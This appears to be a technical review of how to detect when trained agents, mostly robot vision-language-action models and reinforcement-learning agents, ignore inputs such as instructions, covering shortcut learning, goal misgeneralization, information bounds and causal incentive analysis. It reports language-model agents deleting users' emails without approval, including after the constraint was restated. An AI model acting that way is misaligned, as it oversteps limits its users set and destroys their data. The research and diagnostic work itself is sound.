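# Detecting when a trained agent disregards inputs its designers expected it to rely on

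## What it means for an agent to disregard an input

A trained agent can perform well without using an input that its designers meant it to follow. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A simulated robot arm was trained on a scene of groceries with an instruction that named the tomato sauce. The researchers then changed only the instruction, so that it named the barbecue sauce, which was in plain view and within reach. The arm still picked up the tomato sauce. The four robot-control models in this simulated test went to the object named in the old instruction in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of attempts. With their original instructions, the same models succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time on tasks of this type, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

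The likely cause is the training data. Jiang and colleagues point out that many robot datasets repeatedly pair a scene with one target object, so an agent can work out what to do from the picture alone.

### Basic terms

A *policy* is the learned function that maps what an agent receives to what it does. For a robot arm, researchers often write it as π(a | o, l), the probability of each action a given the observation o and the instruction l. An *intended input* is any input that the designers expected to determine the action, such as an instruction, a goal marker, a sensor reading, a message or a stored memory. It is a *redundant input* if, on the training data, it adds no information about the right action beyond what the other inputs provide. For example, if a particular arrangement of groceries appears in training only with requests for tomato sauce, the words "tomato sauce" are redundant.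 The arrangement is then a *proxy*, something that matched the intended input in training but may not match it later. A proxy can also be a goal, and researchers use the term *goal misgeneralization* when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct.

A test is *in-distribution* if its cases come from the same mix of situations as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* if they do not. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of visual shortcuts in robot policies, illustrates the difference. Suppose training pairs task A with visual cue A, and task B with visual cue B. An in-distribution test keeps those pairs, while an out-of-distribution test swaps the cues, so that task A appears with cue B and task B with cue A. The swapped pairs combine familiar objects and words in a new way. Each is a *distinguishing case*,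 a situation in which following the intended input and following the proxy lead to different behaviour.

Most of the recent evidence comes from two kinds of agent. One is the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot or vehicle motion. *FoveaVLA* (2026) describes the common way to build one, which is to take a network already trained on images and text, add a component that outputs actions, and train the whole to imitate robot demonstrations. The model produces a short run of movements, the controller carries out the first few, and the model plans again from new images. Imitation training rewards the model for matching the demonstrator's movements, regardless of which inputs it used to match them.

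A *language-model agent* is a text-generating network that runs in a loop with tools. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) defines an agent by that loop, in which it receives observations, keeps track of state, decides, acts, and adapts to the outcome. The model works from its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. According to *Memorix* (2026), a paper on memory for such agents, the model writes a request to a tool, the result enters the context, and the model continues from there. The agent's intended inputs include the user's instructions, the tool results, and any notes from earlier sessions.

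### Three questions inside one

"Does the agent use this input?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

*Availability* is whether the information in the input can be recovered from the agent's internal activity. Researchers usually test for it with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how early probing studies looked for facts such as sentence length in a layer's activity and built up a large catalogue of what networks contain. But a network can contain information without using it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites language models that encode grammatical properties irrelevant to the task they learned. It also cites studies of human vision in which an object's category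 can be read from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorize the object.

*Influence on action* is how much the action changes when one input changes and everything else stays fixed. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, a study of a driving model, state it as a formula. In notation that fits any policy, it reads:

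Δ(c) = D( π(· | x₁, c), π(· | x₀, c) )

Here x₁ and x₀ are two values of the input under test, c is everything else the policy receives, and D is a divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In the driving study, the two values are a road with an obstacle and the same road without it, c is the car's own recent motion, and the distributions are over planned trajectories. Cercola and colleagues use simpler measures, such as how far ahead the planned path reaches. The formula doesn't define "too little" influence, so they call an input's influence insufficient when two conditions both hold: it is small compared with the influence of another input that clearly changes the plan, and the plan still runs into the obstacle.

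*Adherence* is whether the action changes to match the new input. An arm that hesitates or drops things when told "barbecue sauce" is influenced by the instruction, but it adheres only if it goes for the barbecue sauce.

If two instructions call for different actions and the policy carries out both correctly, its actions must differ, so adherence implies influence. If the actions differ, information about the instruction must have passed through the network, so influence implies availability somewhere, even if a probe at one layer misses it. Neither implication holds in reverse, so a successful probe is only weak evidence about behaviour.

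All three also apply to one input at a time. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the requested object in a familiar scene and saw robot arms return to where it used to be. The arm may be repeating the scene's old task regardless of the instruction, or it may be taking the object's name from the instruction and going to where that object stood in training. To separate these explanations, the researchers left the scene unchanged and requested a different object. Three of six VLAs still went to the old task's location. The other three mostly went to the new object's training location, so the instruction strongly influenced them, but they neglected the object's current position.

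### Four policies at one table

An invented example shows what different tests detect. A table holds a cup and a bowl. In training, the cloth on the table was always blue when the instruction was "pick up the cup" and red when it was "pick up the bowl", so the instruction is redundant and the cloth's color is a proxy for it. Four policies have learned this task, and each succeeds in 98 of 100 attempts on the trained pairs of cloth and instruction.

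Now the tester says "pick up the bowl" with the blue cloth in place. Two of the policies take the cup 98 times and the bowl twice, as before. One of them never encodes the instruction, and the other encodes it but doesn't use it to choose an object. A policy that reacts wrongly to the instruction takes the cup 58 times, takes the bowl twice, and closes its gripper on nothing 40 times. A policy that follows the instruction takes the bowl 98 times. With the red cloth, the results are the same except that the cup and bowl are swapped.

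Here D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and it ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For the policy that reacts wrongly, the probability of picking the cup falls by 0.40 and the probability of an empty grasp rises by 0.40, so the influence is 0.40. Suppose also that, when the instruction is blank, this policy fumbles just as often, while the policy that follows instructions picks an object at random.

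| Policy | Success on trained pairs | Success with instruction blank | Probe accuracy | Influence | Takes the named object after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never encodes the instruction | 98% | 98% | 50% | 0 | 2% |
| Encodes it without effect | 98% | 98% | 100% | 0 | 2% |
| Reacts to it wrongly | 98% | 58% | 100% | 0.40 | 2% |
| Follows it | 98% | 50% | 100% | 0.96 | 98% |

All four policies have the same success rate on the trained pairs, so more trials of that kind would not tell them apart. Blanking the instruction identifies the two policies that it does not affect, but it makes the policy that fumbles look much like the one that obeys. The swap identifies the obedient policy, but the other three look alike if the tester counts only successes. Recording what the arm did when it failed is more informative. *When Listening Becomes Easier* therefore reports a separate shortcut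 rate, the share of crossed cases in which the policy attempts the task that the cue suggests. Here that rate would be 98 per cent for the two policies unaffected by blanking and 58 per cent for the fumbling one.

Behavioural tests of the instruction cannot distinguish a policy that never encodes it from one that encodes it but does not use it. Telling them apart requires a probe that predicts the instruction from the network's internal activations. The tester must train and score the probe on an equal mix of all four combinations of cloth and instruction, so that the colour of the cloth does not predict the instruction. If the tester used only the pairs from the agent's training, the probe could score 100 per cent on either policy by reading the colour. The distinction matters for repair, because information already in the network may only need to be connected to the action, whereas missing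 information must first be encoded.

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, ran an experiment of this kind. Their agents walked through a T-shaped maze with a floor of grass or sand to find a reward pill at the left or right end. Agent A trained only on mazes in which the floor type indicated the pill's position, while agent B trained on all four combinations of floor type and pill position. When the floor type still indicated the pill's position, both agents chose left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. The researchers then set the pill's position independently of the floor. With the pill on the left, agent B still chose left with probability 0.996, but agent A did so with probability 0.536, close to chance. When the researchers set the floor type instead, it almost completely determined which way agent A turned,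 while agent B turned each way about half the time.

The two agents' training makes their behaviour unusually easy to explain. An analyst who did not know about the floor would have learned from moving the pill that agent A was not following it, but would still have had to find out what the agent was following. Déletang and colleagues warn that this second step can be much harder. Ordinary records seldom help with either step because the relevant inputs vary together. In logged driving, as Cercola and colleagues note, obstacles, speed, road layout and the driver's habits all change at once, and a car rarely keeps moving at speed towards a stationary obstacle in its path.

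### Three look-alikes

An agent may fail to do what an input called for because it cannot carry out the action, not because it disregarded the input. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave three VLAs feasible new instructions in familiar scenes, and average success was 20 per cent. When they removed the object that training had paired with each scene and repeated the same instructions, success doubled to 40 per cent. The models could therefore perform at least some of the tasks they had been failing, and the old object had been diverting them. The remaining 60 per cent is harder to interpret, and inability may account for a good part of it. Cercola and colleagues checked ability more directly by supplying the stopping requirement to the trajectory-generating part of the driving model, which then produced safe braking wherever enough distance remained.

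Sometimes the input never reaches the agent. Willison (2026) reproduced an account by Summer Yue, who had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion and added "don't action until I tell you to". Her inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which a summary replaces the earlier conversation to free space in the context window. The summary omitted her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation experimentally in *Lost in Context Compaction*, using an agent that ran on the language model gpt-oss-120b. None of the 100 sessions contained an unapproved deletion before compaction, but 30 did afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the constraint, so the model could not have disregarded it. When the researchers restated the constraint after compaction, 13 sessions in 100 still contained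 unapproved deletions. These 13 are much better candidates for disregard, because the model had the constraint when it deleted the emails.

Files raise a similar difficulty. *Memorix* explains that rule files enter the context automatically, while ordinary files enter only if the agent opens them. A note in an unopened file cannot influence the agent, but an agent that never opens the file may still have disregarded another input, such as an instruction to check the notes first.

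The last case that can be mistaken for disregard is an input that was rightly irrelevant at that moment. Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, translated a robot benchmark's instructions into nine other languages and compared the models' internal states at each step with those under English. The differences were concentrated in certain steps, and at many others the wording hardly mattered. A robot arm that is already lowering the right object into place needs little more from the instruction. Instructions also expire. Wang and colleagues treat a user's constraint as binding only until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends. A redundant input is different because it could still call for another action in another situation. If the designers would have wanted the agent to act the same way in the same situation even had the input been different, the input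 should have no influence.

### Kinds of evidence

Theoretical work identifies when training gives a policy no incentive to use an input. Paired training runs compare a policy with a *blind baseline*, trained without the intended input, to see how well a policy can do the task without it. *Ablation* removes or blanks an input, or a component inside the network, to find out what depends on it. A *substitution test* replaces the input with a different valid one while keeping everything else the same, as the request for barbecue sauce did. Specially built environments separate a goal from its proxy. Probes and interventions on a network's internals test whether information is available there and how it affects action. Experiments on language-model agents extend these methods to memories, messages and tool results. Records of agents in use contain failures that nobody staged, but the look-alikes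 are hard to exclude because the other inputs weren't held fixed.

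## Theory: when training gives an agent no reason to use an input

In the example of the cup and the bowl, a policy could do equally well in training by following the cloth or the instruction. Two bodies of theory describe such cases precisely. Information theory limits how much an instruction can improve an imitator's predictions, and causal influence diagrams show which observations can raise an optimal agent's reward. Both describe the behavior that training rewards, which is not always the behavior a network learns.

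### The information bound

The *entropy* of a variable, written H, is the average uncertainty about its value. Its unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If the possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy can also be conditional. H(l | o) is the uncertainty about the instruction l that remains, on average, once someone has seen the scene o. H(a | o) is the uncertainty about the demonstrator's action a that remains after seeing the scene, and H(a | o, l) is what remains after also reading the instruction. The *conditional mutual information* between instruction and action is the difference that reading the instruction makes:

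I(a; l | o) = H(a | o) − H(a | o, l)

Mutual information is symmetric, so the action reveals as much about the instruction as the instruction reveals about the action:

I(a; l | o) = H(l | o) − H(l | o, a)

The last term is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing both the scene and the action. It can't be negative, because an instruction is one of a set of distinct sentences. Dropping it gives the bound:

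I(a; l | o) ≤ H(l | o)

The information an instruction adds about the action can't exceed the uncertainty there was about the instruction. If an agent can tell what the request will be by looking at the table, hearing the request adds no information about the action.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, extend the bound to the training loss. An imitator's loss is the average of −log π(a | o, l), which is low when the policy gives high probability to what the demonstrator did. The lowest loss that any policy can reach is H(a | o, l) with the instruction and H(a | o) without it. The gap between them is the mutual information, so if H(l | o) is at most some small number ε, then

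best loss with instruction ≤ best blind loss ≤ best loss with instruction + ε

Xu and colleagues argue that ε is small in most robot datasets. Each demonstration pairs many camera frames with one instruction, and demonstrations with different instructions rarely contain similar frames. If a drawer is in view, for example, the instruction is probably to open or close it, and the image usually shows which of the two is possible.

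### Three scenes in numbers

If every task in a scene calls for a different action and the policy carries out whatever it attempts, then the action determines the instruction, so the mutual information equals H(l | o).

| Tasks that occur in the scene | H(l \| o) | Best success rate without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 bits | 100% |
| Four, equally likely | 2 bits | 25% |
| Two, split 95/5 | 0.29 bits | 95% |

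The 0.29 is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322, where 0.074 and 4.322 are −log₂ of 0.95 and 0.05. A blind policy can succeed 95 per cent of the time only by always performing the common task, so it fails on every request for the rare one. A blind imitator that reproduces the frequencies in its data picks the rare task at random 5 per cent of the time, so it succeeds in 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 per cent, of attempts. On a test with the same mix of tasks, either policy's failures could look like occasional mistakes in carrying out the requested task.

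Experiments in *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fit the first two rows. Robot policies trained without instructions did well when each scene had one task but mostly failed when several tasks shared a scene.

The mutual information can be lower than the bound, H(l | o). If a dataset has four equally common wordings of the same request, H(l | o) is 2 bits, but the mutual information is zero because the wording has no bearing on the action. Adding paraphrases therefore gives a policy no new reason to use the instruction, and the dataset needs different requests in the same scene instead.

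The success rates can also differ greatly even when ε is small. In the scene with four tasks, suppose each demonstration lasts 100 frames. In the first five frames, the arm hasn't moved towards any object, and all four tasks look alike. After that, the arm's position shows which task is under way. The entropy is 2 bits for five frames and zero for the other 95, an average of 0.1 bits per frame. A blind policy would come close to the best possible loss but still choose the wrong object three times in four.

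The size of ε also depends on which scenes count as the same. No two camera images match pixel for pixel, so a network that memorized every training image could recall the instruction that came with each, and ε would be zero for any dataset. The bound is useful only when o stands for features that recur across demonstrations, such as which objects are on the table.

### What the bound leaves open

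The inequality doesn't imply that a trained model will ignore the instruction, though this often happens in practice. Fang and colleagues, for instance, saw VLAs carry out a scene's familiar task even when the instruction was empty. Lian and colleagues, who derive the same inequality, go further. They write that when the scene fixes the instruction, the mutual information vanishes, "theoretically preventing the model from learning any dependency" between action and instruction beyond what the images already capture. Xu and colleagues likewise conclude that the final learned model ignores the instruction.

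In the cloth example, a policy that follows the instruction and one that follows the cloth have the same loss on the trained pairs. On those pairs, the mutual information between instruction and action, given the scene, is also zero for both, so that measure can't be used to tell which policy training produced.

The argument in *LangForce* also runs through Bayes' rule, and there the gap is visible in the formula:

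π(a | o, l) = p(l | a, o) · p(a | o) / p(l | o)

If the scene determines the instruction, both probabilities of l equal one and the policy reduces to p(a | o), which depends only on the scene. This is correct for the instruction that accompanied the scene in training. Any other instruction has probability zero given that scene, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The theory therefore doesn't predict how the agent will respond to such an instruction, which is the case that would distinguish an agent that uses instructions from one that ignores them. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature, and proposes one based on how a model performs when two features conflict.

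A policy's behaviour in those cases depends on its architecture, its pretraining and how it was optimized. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeat the derivation and also suggest that when the action-producing part of a VLA starts from random values, gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that reduces the loss, favours the image-only solution because it is simpler. They therefore train that part on images and actions before introducing language. In a simulated pick-and-place test with unfamiliar objects, their model succeeded 84 per cent of the time with this two-stage training and 56 per cent without it. The comparison supports the idea that the training procedure matters as well as the data, although success also depends on grasping skill, which the extra stage may have improved.

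The bound makes it harder to explain why two stages help. The 2025 paper argues that using the instruction is the way to reduce the loss further in the second stage. But if the first stage has already reached the best loss possible from images, the instruction can reduce it by at most ε, the same small amount as before. Any larger benefit has to come from something the inequality doesn't cover, such as imperfect prediction in the first stage or a better starting point for the second.

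Studies of image and data classifiers show more clearly which of two equally useful features a network comes to rely on. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial datasets in which two hidden features predicted the label, and varied how strongly each showed in the input. (They call ease of extraction "availability", which differs from the use of the word above.) When both features were right 90 per cent of the time, the networks relied more on the stronger signal. If it was strong enough, they relied more on it even when it was the less accurate of the two. Deeper networks had a larger bias, while purely linear ones had little. In a version with pictures, a standard image network relied more on the larger of two coloured shapes. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) connects this kind of bias to learning speed, because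 the features that scored highest on its measure of availability were those that the network learned early. None of these networks were agents, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that an agent is unlikely to rely equally on the instruction and the scene.

### Requisite observations

The bound applies to imitation. For agents that maximize a reward, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a *causal influence diagram*, a graph with a decision node for the agent's choice, utility nodes for what it tries to maximize, and other nodes for facts about the world. Arrows represent causal influence. An arrow from a fact to the decision node means that the agent knows the fact when it decides. Such a fact is called an *observation*.

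An observation is *material* if removing its arrow into the decision lowers the highest expected utility a policy can achieve. This test compares the best policy with the best blind baseline. Calculating the difference requires every probability in the model, but the shape of the graph is sometimes enough to show that an observation is immaterial.

The test uses *d-separation*, a rule for working out when one variable can carry information about another. Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is blocked. A path can follow arrows in either direction. Observing an intermediate cause or a shared cause blocks any path that runs through it, while a path through a shared effect is blocked until someone observes that effect. For example, a burglar and an earthquake can both set off an alarm. The two are unrelated until someone learns that the alarm rang, after which evidence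 of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

An observation X is *nonrequisite* if the agent's decision and its other observations d-separate X from every utility node that the decision can affect. In symbols:

X ⊥ U_D | (Pa_D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

D is the decision, Pa_D is the set of observations, and U_D is the set of utility nodes downstream of the decision. Any other observation is *requisite*. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. It observes a step count and an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count. The user's physical activity, which the system can't observe, affects both steps and fitness, so the step count is requisite. The distance estimate is connected to fitness only through the step count, which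 the system already has, so the estimate is nonrequisite.

The criterion is *sound*, meaning that a nonrequisite observation can't raise the best achievable utility in any model with that graph, whatever the probabilities. It is also *complete*, meaning that every requisite observation is material in at least one model with that graph. Earlier authors had proved soundness, and Everitt and colleagues supplied what they describe as the first correct proof of completeness. Because the criterion is complete, no test based on the graph alone could rule out more observations, though a requisite observation may still not matter in a particular model.

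A lemma in the same paper shows that an optimal policy keeps the same expected utility if we replace each nonrequisite observation with one fixed possible reading, whatever the real reading is. So there is always an optimal policy that ignores every nonrequisite observation, though other optimal policies may respond to them.

### Response incentives

Designers usually want an agent to respond to more than what it observes directly. For example, they want a robot to respond to what the user wants, which the robot learns about only through the instruction. A policy *responds* to a variable if changing the variable would change the decision in at least one situation. The variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it.

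The test for response incentives first removes the arrows into the decision from all nonrequisite observations. The graph admits a response incentive on a variable if and only if a path of forward arrows still leads from that variable to the decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that this criterion is also sound and complete. They mention a shutdown button as something designers might want an agent to have an incentive to respond to.

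Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well on a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class, which affects attendance and therefore test results, so that number has a response incentive. The reviews of a recent paper have no response incentive because, although the lecturer knows them, they don't affect test results. Student illness does affect results, but it has no response incentive either because the lecturer can't know about it in advance.

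### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin, its only source of reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. These agents often ran to the end even when the coin was elsewhere.

We can treat the choice of destination as a single decision and assume that the agent can see both the coin and the end of the level. Under the rules of the game, the end determines where the coin is, and the coin's position and the agent's destination together determine the reward. The graph therefore has an arrow from coin to reward, so the coin's position is requisite. The end of the level is connected to the reward only through the coin, so it is nonrequisite. This seems backwards for an agent that runs to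 the end and ignores the coin.

In the training levels, the end of the level determines exactly where the coin is, but the graph's arrow from one to the other shows only influence. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 2013) gives a stricter version of d-separation for such cases. If the observed variables fully determine another variable, that variable is also "effectively observed" and can add no information. An agent that sees the end of the level therefore gains nothing from seeing the coin.

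Redrawing the graph gives the same answer. *CoinRun* (2023) points out that "get the coin" and "go to the right" are equivalent reward functions on levels like these, so the arrow into the reward can start from the end of the level instead of the coin. The only path from the coin to the reward then runs back through the end of the level. The agent observes the end of the level, which blocks the path and makes the coin's position nonrequisite. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses diagrams in this way, to describe the structure that a learning algorithm optimizes, which may differ from the true causal structure. Everitt and colleagues note that their results on requisite observations don't depend on the arrows being causal.

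Response incentives depend on causal arrows, so analyzing them requires the original graph. That graph admits a response incentive on the coin. But in the training levels, a policy that always goes to the end is optimal, and it wouldn't respond if someone moved the coin. The coin therefore has no response incentive in those levels, because not every optimal policy responds to it.

If the coin is worth 1 point, the best expected reward is 1 whether the coin is visible or hidden. Now suppose that the coin is somewhere other than the end in 5 per cent of training levels and the agent has time to reach only one place. Going to the end earns 0.95 on average and going to the coin earns 1, so seeing the coin adds 0.05 to the best expected reward. This matches the 95/5 scene, with the coin in place of the instruction. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, placing the coin randomly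 more often made the error less common, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar benefit from widening the range of coin positions.

### Why trained agents depart from the criterion

Applying the criterion requires the right diagram. Designers know the rules of their game and what they want the agent to do, but they may not have noticed that the level generator always puts the coin beside a wall. If they drew the diagram from the rules alone, they would mark the coin as requisite and see no problem. Designers can use the criterion to confirm that a proxy they already suspect makes an input redundant, but not to find a proxy they haven't noticed.

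Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of incentives, so in a diagram an observation worth 0.05 points looks the same as one worth 0.5. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that an arrow from one variable to another doesn't guarantee that the second depends on the first, so a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish that one is present.

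The theorems describe optimal policies, and Everitt and colleagues (2019) call the assumption of perfect rationality "almost always unrealistic". A trained agent may use an input that the criterion classifies as nonrequisite. It may have picked up the habit during pretraining on images and text, and training doesn't penalize the habit if it leaves the reward unchanged. A redundant input can even help an imperfect agent. If coins were easier to recognize than walls, an agent might learn to go to the coin even though going to the end of the level would work equally well. In the 2021 experiments, however, going to the end appeared to be easier to learn.

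An agent may also neglect an input that is requisite and valuable. Hermann and colleagues found this in classifiers that relied on a strong signal instead of a more accurate one. Lian and colleagues warn that more varied robot data won't necessarily prevent it, because training can still exploit links between particular scenes and tasks. In the 95/5 scene, reading the instruction would reduce the loss only on the 5% of demonstrations that show the rare task, so training may end before the network learns to use the instruction.

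## Training the same agent with and without the input

To obtain a blind baseline, researchers train two policies with the same architecture, demonstrations and training procedure, but hide the input from one of them throughout training. They then compare the two in situations like those in training and, ideally, in unfamiliar ones. Removing the input only after training is a different test, because a policy that has always received an instruction may behave erratically without it, whereas a blind policy was trained to act on the other inputs alone.

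### Robots trained without instructions

Lian and colleagues made this comparison with a VLA on three sets of training data. RoboCasa and LIBERO are simulated benchmarks whose test scenes closely resemble their training scenes. Bridge and Fractal are collections of real robot demonstrations, and the team tested the policies trained on them in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different.

| Test | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
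|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (24 tasks) | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |
| SimplerEnv | near 0% | 55.2% |

The gap of about three points on RoboCasa could be due to chance. Each policy made 50 attempts at each task, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about two points. Lian and colleagues took the figure for the policy with instructions from the published results of starVLA, the software framework they used, so the two policies may differ in more than whether they received instructions. Some individual tasks showed larger differences. The blind policy put a bottle in a cabinet in 70 per cent of attempts, compared with 46 per cent for the policy with instructions, but moved an object from a plate to a bowl in only 26 per cent, compared with 60 per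 cent.

LIBERO shows more clearly when the instruction matters. In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene has only one task. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share a scene. The blind policy succeeded 9.8 per cent of the time there, almost exactly the 10 per cent expected of a policy that picked a task at random and always carried it out.

*TurboVLA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a much smaller model. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.6 to 68.5 per cent without language, and the Goal suite dropped most. In a third version, the researchers replaced each sentence with an arbitrary learned code for the task, and the policy still succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time. The policy needed some input that identified the task, but a code worked almost as well as a sentence. A large gap between policies trained with and without language is therefore weak evidence that the one trained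 with it understands language.

The third experiment is harder to interpret. On the Bridge and Fractal training data, the blind policy had an action loss of 0.13, and the policy with instructions had 0.08. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, although the first is about 60 per cent higher, and even a small average difference can hide many wrong choices of object. Lian and colleagues treat the blind policy's results as the key evidence that VLAs learn a visual shortcut, because it fitted its training data reasonably well but almost always failed in the new surroundings of SimplerEnv.

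The collapse shows that a blind policy generalizes badly, but the ordinary policy succeeded in more than half of its attempts in the same unfamiliar scenes. Either it was using its instructions, or training with instructions had given it better visual features. Neither explanation fits the claim that ordinary training had reduced it to a blind policy.

### What the comparison can establish

A strong blind baseline shows that a task can be done without the input, but not that a policy trained with the input ignores it. Fang and colleagues took three VLAs trained with instructions and removed the instructions only at test time. Average success on LIBERO was 69.1 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT, 51.7 per cent for π0.5 and 18.5 per cent for π0. If redundant instructions were always ignored, all three would have scored about 70 per cent, as the blind policies did. On the Object suite, where blind policies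 succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, π0 succeeded only 26.8 per cent of the time. It had come to depend on an instruction it didn't need, though the drop doesn't show whether it was following the words or was just disrupted by their absence.

When the agent trained without the input performs poorly, the comparison supports a firmer conclusion. In the Goal suite, the scene doesn't reveal the task, so a policy that succeeds 97.4 per cent of the time must be getting the task from its instruction. That conclusion covers only the trained instructions in the trained scene, where a policy could identify the task by treating each sentence as a label, as *TurboVLA*'s task codes show.

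### Training against a blind branch

Lian and colleagues also use a blind policy as part of a remedy, which they call LangForce. Xu and colleagues had trained an image-only policy first and added language later, whereas LangForce trains both versions together in one network. The aim is to increase this quantity:

log π(a | o, l) − log p(a | o)

The difference is positive when the instruction makes the demonstrated action easier to predict than it is from the scene alone. If both probabilities are accurate, the average difference over the data is the conditional mutual information described above. By Bayes' rule, the difference also equals log p(l | a, o) − log p(l | o), which measures how much the action helps identify the instruction.

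To get both versions from one network, the researchers add 64 learned tokens, called action queries, to the model's input. The part of the network that produces movements receives only the model's internal states at these tokens. The model processes its input in order, and each token can draw only on what came before it. When the queries come after the image but before the instruction, they form a blind branch. When they come after both, they form a branch with access to the instruction. The training loss combines the two:

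loss = 0.7 × (action loss with instruction) + 0.3 × (blind action loss) − 0.1 × (ratio term)

Only the branch that receives the instruction runs when the robot is in use. In SimplerEnv, LangForce succeeded in 66.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 55.2 per cent for the ordinary version of the model.

| Version | Average success in SimplerEnv |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 55.2% |
| Ordinary policy, also trained to predict the instruction from the image | 56.9% |
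| Action queries only | 57.5% |
| Both branches, without the ratio term | 61.3% |
| Full LangForce | 66.5% |

The ratio term accounts for about five points, but the theory doesn't clearly explain why. In the published formula, the term compares how well the model predicts the instruction from the image plus the blind queries with how well it predicts the instruction from the image alone. The blind queries depend only on the image, so they can't add information about the instruction that the image lacks. Training also holds the second prediction fixed. The term can therefore improve only if the model gets better at guessing the instruction from the scene, which Lian and colleagues themselves warn can strengthen the shortcut.

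Higher success doesn't prove better use of language. An attempt in SimplerEnv can fail because the robot chose the wrong object or because it dropped the right one, and the average success rate doesn't separate the two. On RoboCasa, LangForce raised success at putting the bottle in the cabinet from 46 to 72 per cent, but the blind policy, trained without instructions, had already reached 70, so language isn't needed to explain the improvement. Better use of language is a better explanation for the results on moving an object from a placemat to a bowl, where LangForce reached 62 per cent, the ordinary policy 44 and the blind policy 32.

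Tests on a real robot arm address the question more directly. Lian and colleagues recorded demonstrations with four vegetables in the same scene. LangForce then succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts, while the ordinary policy succeeded in 71. These totals also don't separate choosing a vegetable from grasping it.

As more direct evidence, Lian and colleagues report that LangForce is more uncertain than the ordinary policy about the instruction after seeing a scene from the Goal suite. They measured this by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for each token of text, which was about 13,000 for LangForce and 5,000 for the ordinary policy. But the suite has only ten tasks, so a model that had learned the possible instructions would have a perplexity of at most about ten. Both models therefore predict the instructions badly, and LangForce's higher perplexity is not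 a sign that it has kept the right amount of uncertainty.

An outside test of LangForce was less favourable. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, built training scenes that each allow between 4 and 16 tasks, so that a policy can't infer the task from the picture. These scenes leave an average of 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task, compared with 0.88 bits in LIBERO. They scored a robot's choice of object or action separately from its success in carrying it out. Most of the nine policies chose much worse when the layout or the combination of words was new. They tried four remedies, including LangForce, and none closed the gap.

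Fang and colleagues use a blind policy in another way, while the robot is running. Their method takes the movement proposed by the ordinary policy and the one proposed by a separately trained blind policy, and exaggerates the difference:

action = blind action + ω × (ordinary action − blind action)

Setting ω above 1 gives the instruction more influence than it has in the ordinary policy. The tests used new instructions in familiar scenes and recorded whether the gripper touched the named object, which measures adherence more directly than task success does. For π0.5, the contact rate rose from 30.8 to 46.3 per cent, and full task success rose from 13.2 to 21.7 per cent. The contact rate rose only to 40.5 per cent when the blind policy was replaced by the ordinary policy with its instruction removed.

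### When an extra input makes the agent worse

In the robot experiments, the blind policy was at best about as good as the ordinary one. Sometimes a blind policy is much better, because the ordinary one uses the extra input as a proxy in place of the input the designers cared about. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two policies learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next, so the light predicts braking very well in the recordings.

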